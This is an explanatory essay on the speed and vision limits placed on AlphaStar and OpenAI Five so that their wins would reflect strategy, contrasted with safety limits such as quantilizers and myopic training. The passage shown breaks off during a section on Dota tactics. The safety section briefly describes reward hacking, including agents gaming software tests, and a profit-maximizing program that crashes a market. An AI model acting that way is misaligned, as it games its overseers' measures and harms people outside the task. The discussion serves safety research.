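# What handicapped AI-versus-human matches were meant to show about strategic skill

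## The games, the matches and the limits placed on the machines

Between 2017 and 2019, OpenAI and DeepMind built AI systems that beat many professionals at popular video games. OpenAI chose Dota 2, a game for two teams of five, and Google's DeepMind chose StarCraft II, which professionals play one against one. The best-known earlier matches between people and machines were in board games. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Dota 2 and StarCraft II run in real time, so a player has to act fast as well as choose well, and a computer can act far faster than any person. Both companies therefore handicapped their systems. Depending on the match, they limited how often the system could act, how soon it could react or how much of the game it could see at once, so that a win would count as evidence of better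 strategy rather than speed.

### How people play the two games

A game of StarCraft II starts with two players in different parts of a map, each with a small base and a few workers that gather resources. Players spend these resources on more workers, buildings, fighting units and research that unlocks stronger units. A player who loses every building loses the game. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and call for different plans, and most professionals specialise in one. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes games of about ten minutes in which a player takes thousands of actions.

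Players call the large-scale side of this work macro, which means running the economy, keeping production going, and deciding when to expand and when to attack. Micro is the close control of individual units, especially in battle. Each player has to do both, so StarCraft players care about actions per minute (APM), the number of commands a player issues in a minute. Professionals average hundreds, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that introduced its StarCraft system. Many of those commands are repeated clicks that do nothing, so a second count, of effective actions, excludes them.

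Fog of war and the camera both limit what a StarCraft player can see. Fog of war is a rule of the game that hides whatever happens in places where the player has no units or buildings nearby, so the player has to send a scout to see it. The camera limits what the screen shows to one patch of the map in detail, beside a small overview of the whole. A player who moves the camera to check on the base stops watching the battle for that moment. Fog of war also applies to a computer program, but the camera limits a program only if somebody builds one into its connection to the game.

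Dota 2 also has fog of war, but each of its ten players controls a single hero with its own spells. The two teams defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the enemy base. Weak computer-controlled soldiers, known as creeps, march at the enemy throughout the game. Players earn gold by killing creeps and heroes and destroying buildings, and they spend it on items that make their heroes stronger. A game lasts about 45 minutes, but much of the strategy comes before it starts, when the teams take turns drafting heroes from a pool of more than a hundred.

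A Dota player controls only one hero, so has less use for a high action rate than a StarCraft player. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's full account of its system, names reaction time as the key measure of dexterity in Dota and actions per minute (APM) as the key measure in StarCraft. The two companies therefore worried about different kinds of speed.

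### How fast hands beat a better plan

A made-up battle shows the problem. Red and Blue each lead a group of identical long-range soldiers. Every soldier has 100 points of health and does 10 points of damage a second. Red has run the better economy, so it brings ten soldiers to Blue's eight. If each side concentrates its fire on one enemy at a time, Red wins with six soldiers left.

If Blue is instead very quick, it can pull each soldier behind the others when that soldier is down to its last 10 points of health. The soldier keeps firing from there while Red's soldiers turn on the next one in front. All eight Blue soldiers keep firing throughout the battle and kill a Red soldier every 1.25 seconds, so Red's force is gone in 12.5 seconds. In that time Red does a little under 690 points of damage, and Blue's soldiers can take 720 between them before any of them has to die. Blue therefore wins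 without losing a soldier, even though Red planned better in every respect.

The calculation is idealised, since real units lose time walking and a real opponent would chase them. But the trick is standard in StarCraft, and it suits the Protoss Stalker, which can learn to teleport a short distance out of danger. The timing is hard for a human playing Blue, who also has a base to run. At the start of the battle, Red's ten soldiers take off 10 points of health in a tenth of a second, so even a delay that short makes the retreat too late.

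Dexterity gives no comparable advantage in chess or Go. Players take turns, the position doesn't change while they think, and physically moving a piece takes no skill. A chess clock penalizes slow thinking, but moving a piece faster doesn't make it more powerful. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) recounts the arguments over whether Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov fairly, which concerned brute-force calculation, human exhaustion and preparation time, not dexterity.

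The final score in a real-time game doesn't separate strategic skill from mechanical advantage. Strategic skill, which Red had, is skill in choosing plans, reading the opponent and adapting. Mechanical advantage, which Blue had, is an edge that comes from speed, precision or perception rather than better choices.

### How the systems learned, and what data they received

All of the systems were neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers. The developers tuned those numbers by reinforcement learning, in which the network plays and a training program scores the outcome, then adjusts the numbers to make choices that led to good scores more likely.

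OpenAI trained its team system, OpenAI Five, through self-play, in which the system plays against copies of itself. It started with random parameters, so the heroes wandered aimlessly in the first games, but recognisable human tactics emerged after some days (OpenAI, 2018). The system played four-fifths of its games against its newest version and the rest against older versions, which kept it from forgetting how to beat styles it no longer used. It received a reward for winning and smaller rewards for actions such as collecting gold and killing heroes. OpenAI (2019) reports that by April 2019 the system had played about 45,000 years' worth of games in ten months.

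Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five used hand-written rules, rather than learning, to buy items, choose the order in which heroes improved their spells and steer the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes. A human player makes those decisions, and some of them are strategic, but in these matches OpenAI's programmers had made them in advance.

DeepMind's system, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate recorded human games. For the later version, Vinyals and colleagues used 971,000 games, all by players in roughly the top fifth of the rankings, and imitation alone produced a system that ranked above 84% of human players. AlphaStar then trained by reinforcement learning in what DeepMind called a league, a growing population of AlphaStar versions that played one another. Some versions, called exploiters, were trained only to find weaknesses in the main versions,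 which then had to learn to cover them. The version that played professionals in December 2018 trained in the league for 14 days, and the later version trained for 44. DeepMind says imitation is part of the reason AlphaStar's average action rate was no higher than a professional's.

All the systems received data directly from the game instead of looking at a screen. At each step OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers, including positions, health and the time left until each spell was ready again. AlphaStar received a list of units and their properties. Neither could see through fog of war. But several times a second, OpenAI Five received information about every visible unit, some of which a human can get only by clicking on that unit. Berner and colleagues say they did this to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied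 the computing bill. They acknowledge the difference but doubt that it biased the comparison with humans much. The data also had gaps. Until shortly before June 2018, they left out the zones where one hero's shrapnel falls, which any human can see. OpenAI saw its system learn to walk out of these zones with its dropping health as the only cue.

### The matches

The companies restricted these matches in two ways. A limit, or cap, such as a maximum action rate, a delay before responding or a restricted view, applies only to the AI system. A simplification changes or narrows the game itself, so it also affects the human opponent. The table lists the two separately. Its first row is based on OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), which gives the dated scores of an early bot that played one-on-one Dota.

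| Date | Match | Result for the AI system | Limits on the machine | Simplifications of the game | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 August 2017 | One-on-one Dota bot v. Blitz, Pajkatt, CC&C, Arteezy, SumaiL | Won 3–0, 2–1, 3–0, 10–0, 6–0 | Actions about as frequent as a human's | One player a side | OpenAI |
| 11 August 2017 | One-on-one Dota bot v. Dendi, on stage | Won 2–0 | Actions about as frequent as a human's | One player a side, same hero for both | OpenAI |
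| 6 June 2018 | OpenAI Five v. staff and audience teams | Won 4–0 | Acts on every fourth frame; reacts in about 80 ms | Same five heroes for both teams, no invisibility, extra couriers | Berner and colleagues |
| 5 August 2018 | OpenAI Five v. commentators and former professionals | Won 2–1 | Reacts in about 200 ms | 18 heroes, extra couriers | Berner and colleagues |
| 9 August 2018 | OpenAI Five v. Team Secret, in private | Lost 1–2 | Reacts in about 200 ms | Small hero pool, extra couriers | Berner and colleagues |
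| 22–23 August 2018 | OpenAI Five v. paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese stars | Lost 0–1, lost 0–1 | Reacts in about 200 ms | Small hero pool, line-ups fixed beforehand | Berner and colleagues |
| October 2018 – February 2019 | OpenAI Five v. Team Lithium, SG Esports, Alliance, in private | Won 3–0, 4–0, 3–0 | Reacts in about 200 ms | Small hero pool | Berner and colleagues |
| December 2018 | AlphaStar v. TLO, then MaNa | Won 5–0, won 5–0 | Delay and average action rate in the human range; no camera | Protoss v. Protoss, one map | DeepMind |
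| January 2019 | AlphaStar v. MaNa, live | Lost 0–1 | Human-range delay and action rate, plus a camera | Protoss v. Protoss, one map | DeepMind |
| 13 April 2019 | OpenAI Five v. OG, the world champions | Won 2–0 | Reacts in 217 ms on average | 17 heroes, no items that give control of extra units | Berner and colleagues |
| 18–21 April 2019 | OpenAI Five v. the public | Won 7,215 games, lost 42 | Reacts in 217 ms on average | 17 heroes, no items that give control of extra units | Berner and colleagues |
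| 2019 | AlphaStar v. anonymous opponents on the ranked ladder | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players | Cap of 22 actions in five seconds, delay, camera | Four of the seven maps in use | Vinyals and colleagues |

Some of these results are weaker evidence than others. The 2017 bot changed almost daily. SumaiL, whom OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) calls the top one-on-one player in the world, lost 6–0 to the newest version and then beat the previous day's version 2–1. The single loss on 5 August 2018 came after OpenAI let the audience pick its system's heroes, and OpenAI (2018) reports that the audience picked badly on purpose. The system's estimated chance of winning was 2.9% before the game began. Of the 7,215 public wins, 3,140 were games that the humans abandoned, some right after the draft.

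In the December 2018 games, TLO, a Zerg professional, had to play Protoss, at which he was very good but not a specialist. MaNa was one of the strongest Protoss players in the world. Thompson (2020) points out in *How AlphaStar Became a StarCraft Grandmaster* that DeepMind used a different version of AlphaStar for every game, so a weakness spotted in one was no help in the next. In January, DeepMind fielded a new version that had to use a camera and had trained for only seven days. MaNa beat it by finding a manoeuvre it handled badly.

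The last row has no score because it describes a rating. The ladder is StarCraft's public ranked matchmaking system, which pairs players of similar strength and rates them by their results. AlphaStar played there under anonymous accounts against people who had agreed that they might face it but did not know which games it was in. Its final version played 30 games with each race on the European server and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three.

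### How the limits and the simplifications worked

The ladder version had the most explicit cap. A software layer between the network and the game allowed at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a second post under that name from October, explains that choosing units, giving them an order and pointing to a target counted together as one action, though the game's own APM counter could register up to three. Moving the camera also counted as an action, though it doesn't in the game's counter. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, told Rock Paper Shotgun in *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* that further caps over longer windows kept the average rate reasonable.

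OpenAI Five's delay came from how often it observed the game and how soon it could act afterward. Dota runs at 30 frames a second, about 33 milliseconds each, and the system observed every fourth frame. In The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018), OpenAI's Greg Brockman explains that in the first version an event waited 1.5 frames on average to be observed and the system could respond one frame later, for a total of 2.5 frames, or roughly 80 milliseconds. OpenAI later let the game run for four more frames while the network computed its response, which raised the total to between five and eight frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds. Fairness was only part of the reason for these choices. Berner and colleagues say that observing every fourth frame brought reactions closer to the human scale and also sped up the games, and that the extra four frames saved computing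 power.

Only DeepMind limited what its system could see; OpenAI Five never had a camera. In December 2018 AlphaStar had detailed information about every visible unit on the map at once, as if playing fully zoomed out. Later versions used a camera interface that gave full detail only for the area in view. This still only roughly matched human conditions, because the ladder version could select its units anywhere on the map, and it could aim more accurately than a person outside the camera view, though less accurately inside it.

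Developers simplified the games because they had not yet built or trained the missing parts. OpenAI's one-on-one bot played Dendi with one hero, Shadow Fiend, on both sides, as Mineski's *TI7* (2017) reported from the event. OpenAI Five went from five heroes to 18, and ended with 17 of the game's 117. Such cuts can greatly affect strategy. In normal Dota, a team shares one courier, which the enemy can kill. Until early August 2018, every hero had its own invulnerable courier. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains that the couriers kept bringing healing items, so OpenAI Five's heroes could continue attacking instead of walking home, and the system's whole high-pressure style relied on this. Many observers felt they were watching a different game. OpenAI went back to a single courier that could be killed for the matches later that month, with six days of training to adjust, and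 did not blame the change for the two losses.

Capping the machine's speed makes a win stronger evidence of strategic skill because it removes a rival explanation, while simplifying the game makes a win weaker evidence because it removes some of the strategy. DeepMind wrote that its December 2018 matches took place without any game restrictions. That was true of the rules, but AlphaStar could play only one race, against that same race, on one map. Both companies tended to tighten the limits on their systems and restore more of the full game at the same time, while also training the systems further, so comparing one row of the table with the next cannot isolate the effect of any single limit.

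## What the limits were for: a fair test of strategy, not safety

The limits on AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were meant to make the matches a fair test of strategy. They weren't safety measures, because a faster game-playing program posed no danger. Safety researchers also propose limiting AI systems, but to prevent harm, and a limit that works well for one purpose can be useless for the other.

### Why DeepMind wanted human limits

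StarCraft's designers built the game for human players, who can only react and act so fast. Vinyals and colleagues write that removing those limits "changes the nature of the game", so they imposed limits on AlphaStar too. A professional player approved the limits.

In StarCraft, the Immortal, a heavily armoured Protoss walker, is a standard counter to the Stalker. If both players field big armies, the one with Immortals should beat the one with Stalkers, so players have good reason to scout what the enemy is building. But a commenter on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an analysis from the research group AI Impacts, noted that a machine with good enough micro (control of individual units) can win that battle with the Stalkers. Such a machine has much less reason to scout or vary its army, so some of StarCraft's strategy is necessary only because human hands are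 slow.

DeepMind's David Choi makes the argument at more length in his 2020 master's thesis, *AlphaStar: Considerations and Human-like Constraints for Deep Learning Game Interfaces*. Choi was a joint first author of the AlphaStar paper and was probably more involved in the interface than in any other part of the project. The thesis starts from the view that superhuman play isn't a goal in itself. Researchers use games because they contain problems that also come up elsewhere, such as planning over long periods with incomplete information, and don't require building a robot. The findings carry over only if the system has to solve those problems to win.

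Choi uses chess to show how this can go wrong even when everybody obeys the rules. Chess becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search if there is no time limit, and a contest in writing efficient code, with hardly any room for planning, if the limit is one microsecond. A researcher who studied either version would learn little about what makes chess interesting.

This is why Choi calls fairness "an important proxy for researching the correct problems". On that view, fairness to MaNa or TLO matters mostly as a sign that AlphaStar is solving the same problem they are. Fairness is an imperfect proxy, though. Experts can make a chess program stronger by designing special observations for it, but Choi objects that this makes the method much harder to use on anything but chess. That would be a drawback even if the human opponent got the same help. Conversely, AlphaStar received a list of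 units while its opponents had to look at a screen, which was somewhat unfair to them but arguably did little harm to a study of strategy.

The developers also thought the limits had changed what AlphaStar learned. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that he was interested in decisions about where to direct attention. A player who can't control a group of units perfectly might move it out of danger, deal with something else and come back later. Only a player who can't do everything at once has to make that decision, and Vinyals said the limits had made AlphaStar's skills possible. TLO told the same reporter that AlphaStar's play had been "a little bit degenerate" before its action rate was capped, often relying on one type of unit and one perfectly executed attack, and that it became more varied soon afterwards. TLO, who co-wrote the AlphaStar paper, was giving his impression rather than a controlled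 comparison.

If TLO is right, it matters that the caps applied during training as well as on match day. A cap added only for the match would have been just as fair to the opponent, but a system that had learned to win through speed would then have played badly. DeepMind would have learned very little from its losses about whether a machine could learn strategy.

Not everybody thought fairness was worth pursuing. Canaan and colleagues report Haomiao Huang's argument that DeepMind wanted techniques for solving real-world problems, so it is good if a system with an unusual strength finds a strategy that uses it. They agree that a high action rate could be very desirable in real-world work that calls for it. This is a good argument against slowing a machine down in practical work, but it doesn't help determine whether AlphaStar beat MaNa through better strategy, because that depends on how much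 its speed contributed to its wins.

### Robot soccer and the essence of a game

RoboCup, an annual robotics competition, has the same problem with physical bodies. Its long-term goal is a team of robots that can beat the world's best human soccer team by 2050. Rossi, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *The human in the loop Perspectives and challenges for RoboCup 2050* that FIFA's rules don't restrict the size or shape of a player. A team could therefore build a robot exactly as big as the goal and stand it between the posts. The team would never concede a goal, but this would show little skill at soccer.

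In *The Essence of Soccer, Can Robots Play Too?*, Stone, Quinlan and Hester (2010) argued that the rules of a match between robots and humans should preserve "the essence of the game", as Canaan and colleagues summarise it. Such a match seems fair to the players, and if the robots won, most people would agree that they had beaten humans at soccer rather than at a similar game.

According to Rossi and colleagues, Stone and the other two wanted robots that weren't too fast, too strong or too precise to count as human-like. Teammates had to differ somewhat in ability and could communicate only through sounds that a person could hear, and the robots' coach had to be in a similar position to a human coach. OpenAI Five would have broken the communication rule because its five heroes shared their observations directly, as Choi notes, while the five human players had to talk to one another.

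Rossi and colleagues note that the rules for matches at chess and Go were fairly easy to define. Soccer tests the body as well as the mind, so someone has to decide which physical differences are part of the contest. That depends on the game. Canaan and colleagues point out that it would be unfair to hand out chess pieces according to how much each player can lift, but nobody objects when the strongest person wins at weightlifting.

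StarCraft lies somewhere between the two. Its fans admire fast hands, and a human champion who wins through speed is still the champion. Capping AlphaStar's speed therefore means deciding which part of the game the match should test. DeepMind wanted to test the part that might be useful outside StarCraft. That's a reasonable research choice, but the rules of StarCraft don't require it.

### What a capped win would prove

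The argument from a capped win to strategic skill works by elimination. It needs all of the following to be true:

1. The machine has no mechanical advantage over its opponent.
2. The game is still the real game, with its strategy intact.
3. The machine wins enough games, against opponents who are strong and have had a chance to prepare, to rule out luck and surprise.

If so, the explanation left standing is that the machine had the better strategy.

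A commenter on the AI Impacts analysis thought the talk of fairness was misguided, because a cap is meant to remove a confounding factor, or rival explanation. Drug researchers similarly make sure that treated patients aren't younger than the rest so that age can't explain the results, not to be fair to the older patients.

It is hard to say exactly how fast a human plays, which makes it hard to show that a machine has no mechanical advantage. Another commenter suggested setting the machine's limits a little below the human level. If the machine still wins, speed can't be the reason, even if nobody knows the exact human level. This makes wins more informative but losses less so, since a machine that loses under a heavy handicap may have lost because of it. The method also works only for the abilities that are limited, so a program that issues half as many commands as a professional could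 still have an edge if it never misclicks.

A third commenter proposed delaying everything the system did by 400 to 500 milliseconds, about twice OpenAI Five's reaction time, instead of copying human limits. The commenter reasoned that a high action rate and perfect accuracy wouldn't help much after a delay that long, so the machine would need interesting strategies to win. That may well be right for StarCraft battles, where positions change quickly. But the delay would also leave the machine with strengths and weaknesses unlike any person's, so a loss would be hard to interpret.

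A match can fail the requirement that it be played on the real game in two ways. The first is to let the AI play without human limits, which by the reasoning of Vinyals and colleagues means the game is no longer StarCraft. A cap also helps with this problem. The second is to simplify the rules, as in the one-on-one Dota games where both sides played the same hero. A cap can't restore the strategy that this removes.

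Luck is easier to quantify. If AlphaStar and MaNa had been equally likely to win each game, independently of the others, AlphaStar would still have had about a 3% chance of winning all five of their December games. Under the same assumptions, OpenAI Five would have had a 25% chance of winning both its games against OG. AlphaStar's final version played a larger sample of 90 games on the ladder and won 61.

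More games don't help much if the humans have no chance to learn from them. A strong player who faces an unfamiliar style may lose several times before learning how to counter it. Vinyals and colleagues used anonymous ladder games to estimate AlphaStar's strength under roughly constant conditions. Opponents who don't know they are facing AlphaStar can hardly prepare for it, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that such games don't directly measure how well opponents could exploit it in repeated play.

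Even if every condition holds, a win shows only that the capped system used better strategy than the opponents it beat, such as good amateurs. It doesn't show where that strategy came from, and some of OpenAI Five's came from hand-written rules.

### Limits meant to prevent harm

Safety researchers start from a different problem. The goal a designer gives an AI system may leave out things the designer cares about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives an example in *New paper* (2015). Someone tells a program to make money on the stock market. The program is an expected utility maximizer, meaning it always picks the action with the highest expected score. If the most profitable action would also crash the market, the program takes it anyway, because its score doesn't penalize a crash.

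The problem hardly arises in StarCraft, where the goal is to win and DeepMind wanted AlphaStar to do just that. DeepMind could therefore push the system towards that goal as hard as it liked. With the stock market program, pushing harder towards the stated goal causes the damage.

The MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a design called a quantilizer for cases like this. It needs a trusted distribution, a source of actions that are acceptably safe on average, such as a record of what people usually do. The quantilizer ranks those actions by the stated goal, keeps the top fraction, q, and picks one at random, in proportion to how common each is in the trusted distribution. It imitates the trusted distribution when q is 1 and becomes an ordinary maximizer, choosing the best action on the list, as q approaches zero.

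Suppose human traders have written 1,000 trading plans, and the trusted distribution gives each the same probability. The least profitable plan earns $1 million, the next $2 million, and so on up to $1 billion. The most profitable plan also crashes the market and costs other people $20 billion. The plans' scores include only profit, so the program has no information about this harm.

| How the program picks a plan | Average profit | Chance of a crash | Expected cost to others |
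|---|---|---|---|
| Any plan (q = 1) | $500.5 million | 0.1% | $20 million |
| Top tenth (q = 0.1) | $950.5 million | 1% | $200 million |
| Top hundredth (q = 0.01) | $995.5 million | 10% | $2 billion |
| Best plan only | $1 billion | 100% | $20 billion |

The program that picks from the top tenth makes 95% of the maximizer's profit with a hundredth of its risk. Narrowing the choice to the top hundredth adds only $45 million to the average profit but $1.8 billion to the expected cost. Moderate selection therefore gives most of the benefit without most of the danger, which comes from the last bit of optimization. This is partly because the example's numbers put the disaster at the top of the list.

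The guarantee behind this doesn't depend on those numbers. If the trusted distribution gives action a probability D(a), keeping only the top fraction q raises the probability of each surviving action to at most D(a)/q. Expected cost is the sum of every action's probability times its cost, so as long as no cost is negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. With q at 0.1, it is at most ten times as high. This holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. No other method with the same guarantee can achieve a higher expected score, because guaranteeing this bound for every possible pattern of costs requires keeping each action's probability at or below D(a)/q, and the quantilizer gives the highest-scoring actions all the probability that limit allows.

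*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, even for someone who can't tell which apple is rotten. But the paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Records of human trading might be a poor guide to safety if the program trades a thousand times as much money as any human did.

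The guarantee also weakens quickly over a series of choices. If the quantilizer makes three choices in a row, each from the top tenth, a particular harmful sequence can become 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, times as likely as under the trusted distribution. A StarCraft player takes thousands of actions in a game, so a bound calculated this way would become useless early in the game. For the guarantee to mean much, the quantilizer has to choose between whole plans, which requires a trusted distribution of whole plans.

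*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the intuition for why limiting how strongly a system optimizes might make it safer. Reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way the designers didn't intend, should take more optimization to discover than the intended behaviour, so a system that optimizes less strongly should be less likely to find it. But the paper describes this as unlikely to be a worthwhile safety measure, because it makes the system worse at planning and acting on every task, including harmless ones.

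The paper is more favourable to myopic training, which limits how far ahead a system is rewarded for planning. No update depends on anything that happens after a fixed time horizon, so the system has no incentive to set up elaborate schemes whose rewards come later. The paper cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which language-model agents trained this way, with approval of their steps as part of the reward, avoided multi-step reward hacks. One experiment involved writing software and the tests for it.

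Myopic training would have ruined AlphaStar as a test of strategy. A StarCraft player who builds an extra base early gives up some strength now for a better economy several minutes later. A system that never learned from such delayed effects would have little reason to build one. DeepMind was trying to measure the ability to plan for delayed effects, which a safety researcher might want to remove.

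### Why one kind of limit can't do the other's job

DeepMind limited how AlphaStar carried out its choices, but not what it could choose. A quantilizer weakens the search for a good choice without limiting how fast the system acts.

Each limit would therefore work badly in the other's place. The stock market program could still crash the market under AlphaStar's cap on actions, perhaps with one large order. A quantilizer that chose at random from the top tenth of a collection of StarCraft games could still be unfairly fast if the games came from other programs. Choi mentions bots that issue tens of thousands of distinct actions a minute. If the games came from humans, the speed might be about right, but the program would be designed to pass up better plans, so we would learn little from its losses about how good its strategy could be.

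AlphaStar's training did include something that resembles a quantilizer. To help the system discover strategies, Vinyals and colleagues penalized it whenever its action probabilities departed from those of an earlier version that had only imitated people. For example, if AlphaStar had learned to fight well with ground units, it would lose more often when it first tried aircraft and used them clumsily. Trial and error alone would then steer it away from aircraft before it learned to use them well. Staying close to human play kept AlphaStar trying such strategies. However, training can still move an action's probability far from the human level if that wins enough extra games, whereas a quantilizer strictly limits how far any action's probability can rise.

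Choi treats safety constraints on interfaces as a separate line of work, in which researchers limit how much a system can explore while it learns. DeepMind didn't have to worry about exploration, because a hopeless attack by AlphaStar in training used up only computing time. DeepMind trained the exploiters to find ways AlphaStar could fail.

Rare failures barely affect a match result, which depends on the typical game, but a single one can be the whole of a safety problem. OpenAI Five lost about one in 173 of its public games, which is a superb record even allowing for the games that humans abandoned. A trading program that crashed the market on one trading day in 173 would do so more than once a year. The quantilizer in the example above, which picks from the top tenth, is riskier still. If it picked a fresh plan every day from a similar list, it would have a 63% chance of causing at least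 one crash within 100 days.

A good record can also mislead about safety. *Embedded Agency* discusses Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they select hard for it. Some of these failures appear only when optimization becomes powerful enough, and the worst kind, in which an adversary manipulates the measure, may stay hidden until testing is over. This matters less for a StarCraft match, which only has to show how well this version played, not predict how a stronger one would behave.

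If the limits left AlphaStar with a small edge in precision, its win would be weaker evidence of strategic skill, but the edge would do no other harm. Researchers could use the replays to work out how much it had mattered and arrange a rematch with tighter limits. An advantage over humans doesn't automatically make a system unsafe. For example, a chess program that beats every living player doesn't endanger them. A safety limit, by contrast, has to cover the abilities that could do harm, whether or not they exceed a person's, and a mistake in setting it may be irreversible.

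RoboCup robots will need limits for both fairness and safety. Rossi and colleagues report that ASIMO, a humanoid robot made by Honda, runs at up to 9 kilometres an hour, about a fifth of Usain Bolt's top speed, so its speed would not be unfair to human opponents. But other humanoid robots weigh around 80 kilograms, and even a slow robot can fall on somebody. Tougher outer shells and stronger motors would help robots survive a match but make collisions more dangerous for the human players. One remedy Rossi and colleagues consider comes from industrial robots, which detect a collision and stop within milliseconds. No human reacts that quickly, so a fairness rule that slowed all of a robot's reactions to human speed would disable this protection. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, a robot running as fast as ASIMO would travel another half a metre before it began to stop.

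## The view that the wins showed superior strategy

When DeepMind announced AlphaStar's wins over TLO and MaNa in January 2019, it said that AlphaStar had issued fewer commands than either player and hadn't reacted unusually fast. It therefore attributed the wins to "superior macro and micro-strategic decision-making, rather than superior click-rate". OpenAI's Brockman made a similar claim about Dota in *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*, the speech that opened the match against OG. He said that playing Dota takes innovation, creativity and understanding, and called OpenAI Five's play "truly creative". Several of the professionals who lost to the two systems also praised the systems' decisions.

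### Fewer clicks and slower reactions

In December 2018, AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute (APM), against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It took 350 milliseconds on average to react, while Berner and colleagues put a typical human's visual reaction time at about 250. AlphaStar was slower on both measures, so it should have lost all ten games if speed alone decided StarCraft.

DeepMind also argued that AlphaStar's view of the whole map didn't explain its wins. It found that AlphaStar switched its attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, a rate similar to TLO's and MaNa's. It also trained a version that had to use a camera. On DeepMind's internal leaderboard, this version was nearly as strong as the one without a camera, but it later lost to MaNa.

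DeepMind's phrase "micro-strategic" includes decisions such as which enemy to shoot first or which soldier to pull back, so DeepMind wasn't claiming that AlphaStar won through its economy and overall plan alone. A player can make these decisions correctly without clicking fast, but carrying them out in time may require speed, as it did for Blue in the made-up battle between Red and Blue. Someone could therefore accept DeepMind's conclusion and still think that AlphaStar won mainly by controlling its units better.

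The argument that AlphaStar must have won through strategy because speed had been ruled out depends entirely on whether the action and delay figures measure speed fairly. An average can hide short bursts of speed in battle. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either human player's.

Vinyals was more cautious in *Oriol Vinyals*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. DeepMind had studied how often professionals act over stretches of time, set limits towards the high end, and discarded any action above them. He thought the limits were probably a bit too high. He was willing to claim that AlphaStar played at a professional level, but not that it was superhuman or impossible to beat. That claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't establish how much of AlphaStar's level came from strategy.

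### What AlphaStar chose to do

AlphaStar's choices are a better place to look for strategy. It built more workers than professionals usually do. A standard StarCraft II base has eight mineral patches, and two workers can mine a patch without getting in each other's way, so players tend to stop at about 16. Another six workers bring in little extra income and cost 300 minerals, enough to cover the mineral cost of two Stalkers.

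Extra workers are useful as insurance. If a raid kills six workers, a player who had 16 loses more than a third of that base's mineral income, while a player who had 22 still has 16 and loses very little. The spare workers can also start mining at a new base as soon as it's ready.

According to DeepMind, this habit emerged during training in the league. Early versions favoured risky surprise attacks. Later ones dropped these and found other ways to win, such as building the extra workers, or sacrificing two Oracles (Protoss flying units) to disrupt the enemy's workers. The league versions were playing one another, so an advantage over humans in speed or precision can't explain why one strategy replaced another. That makes the league good evidence that AlphaStar learned strategy, regardless of how informative its APM figures are. But it doesn't show that the extra workers were why MaNa lost,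 or that they would suit a slower player.

TLO was most impressed by AlphaStar's judgement of when to fight. When DeepMind presented the ladder version in October 2019, it quoted him as saying that the system was very good at assessing its position and choosing exactly when to engage or disengage. He also found its control precise but not beyond what a human could achieve in theory. A third professional, Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, thought AlphaStar had the speed of the best professionals but used its own strategies. These opinions are well informed, but they come from players who advised DeepMind, in quotes that DeepMind chose, and they concern a version with a tighter cap than the one that beat TLO and MaNa.

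Judging when to fight is a strategic skill, because a player has to estimate the strength of an army that may be partly hidden and decide whether the likely gain is worth the risk. But the right decision also depends on how well the player can control the units. In the made-up battle, Blue should attack ten soldiers with eight only if Blue has very quick hands, and should otherwise retreat. A system with a mechanical advantage would be right to take fights that a human should refuse, and winning them would make its judgement look good. TLO's praise is therefore only as strong as the evidence that AlphaStar played at human speed.

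MaNa said in January that it was impressive to see advanced moves and a different strategy in almost every game. But DeepMind fielded a different version of AlphaStar in each game, so the variety shows that the league had found many workable strategies, not that one player was adapting to MaNa. Vinyals said that two of the ten versions relied on what players call cheese, meaning sneaky gambles such as hiding buildings near the enemy's base. Cheese is a strategic choice that needn't require much speed, but it works best against an opponent who doesn't expect it.

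MaNa also said the games made him realize how much his play relied on forcing human opponents into mistakes. His remark could mean that AlphaStar made better decisions under pressure, or just that it rarely made mechanical errors.

Some outsiders were also convinced. Ben Weber had challenged researchers ten years earlier to build a professional-level bot for the first StarCraft. In *What follows AlphaStar for Academic AI Researchers?*, Weber (2019) declared StarCraft a solved problem and credited AlphaStar with scouting much as professionals do, fighting constantly to gather information and put opponents under pressure. Yet Weber agreed that its use of Stalkers wasn't humanly possible, and couldn't tell whether it was reasoning ahead about what the opponent would build. Weber's goal had always been a bot that could beat professionals, so inhuman control didn't count against AlphaStar. That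 control is harder to set aside when judging whether AlphaStar out-thought MaNa.

### Pressure, shared gold and early revivals in Dota 2

In Dota, each team starts by splitting its heroes between three paths called lanes. OpenAI Five was trained without data from human games, and in June 2018 OpenAI reported that it repeatedly gave up its own safest lane to control the enemy's safest lane. This moved the fighting to an area that was harder for the opponent to defend. Professionals had adopted the same tactic only in the previous few years, and the commentator Blitz said it had taken him eight years of play, and a tip from the professional team Team Liquid, to learn it.

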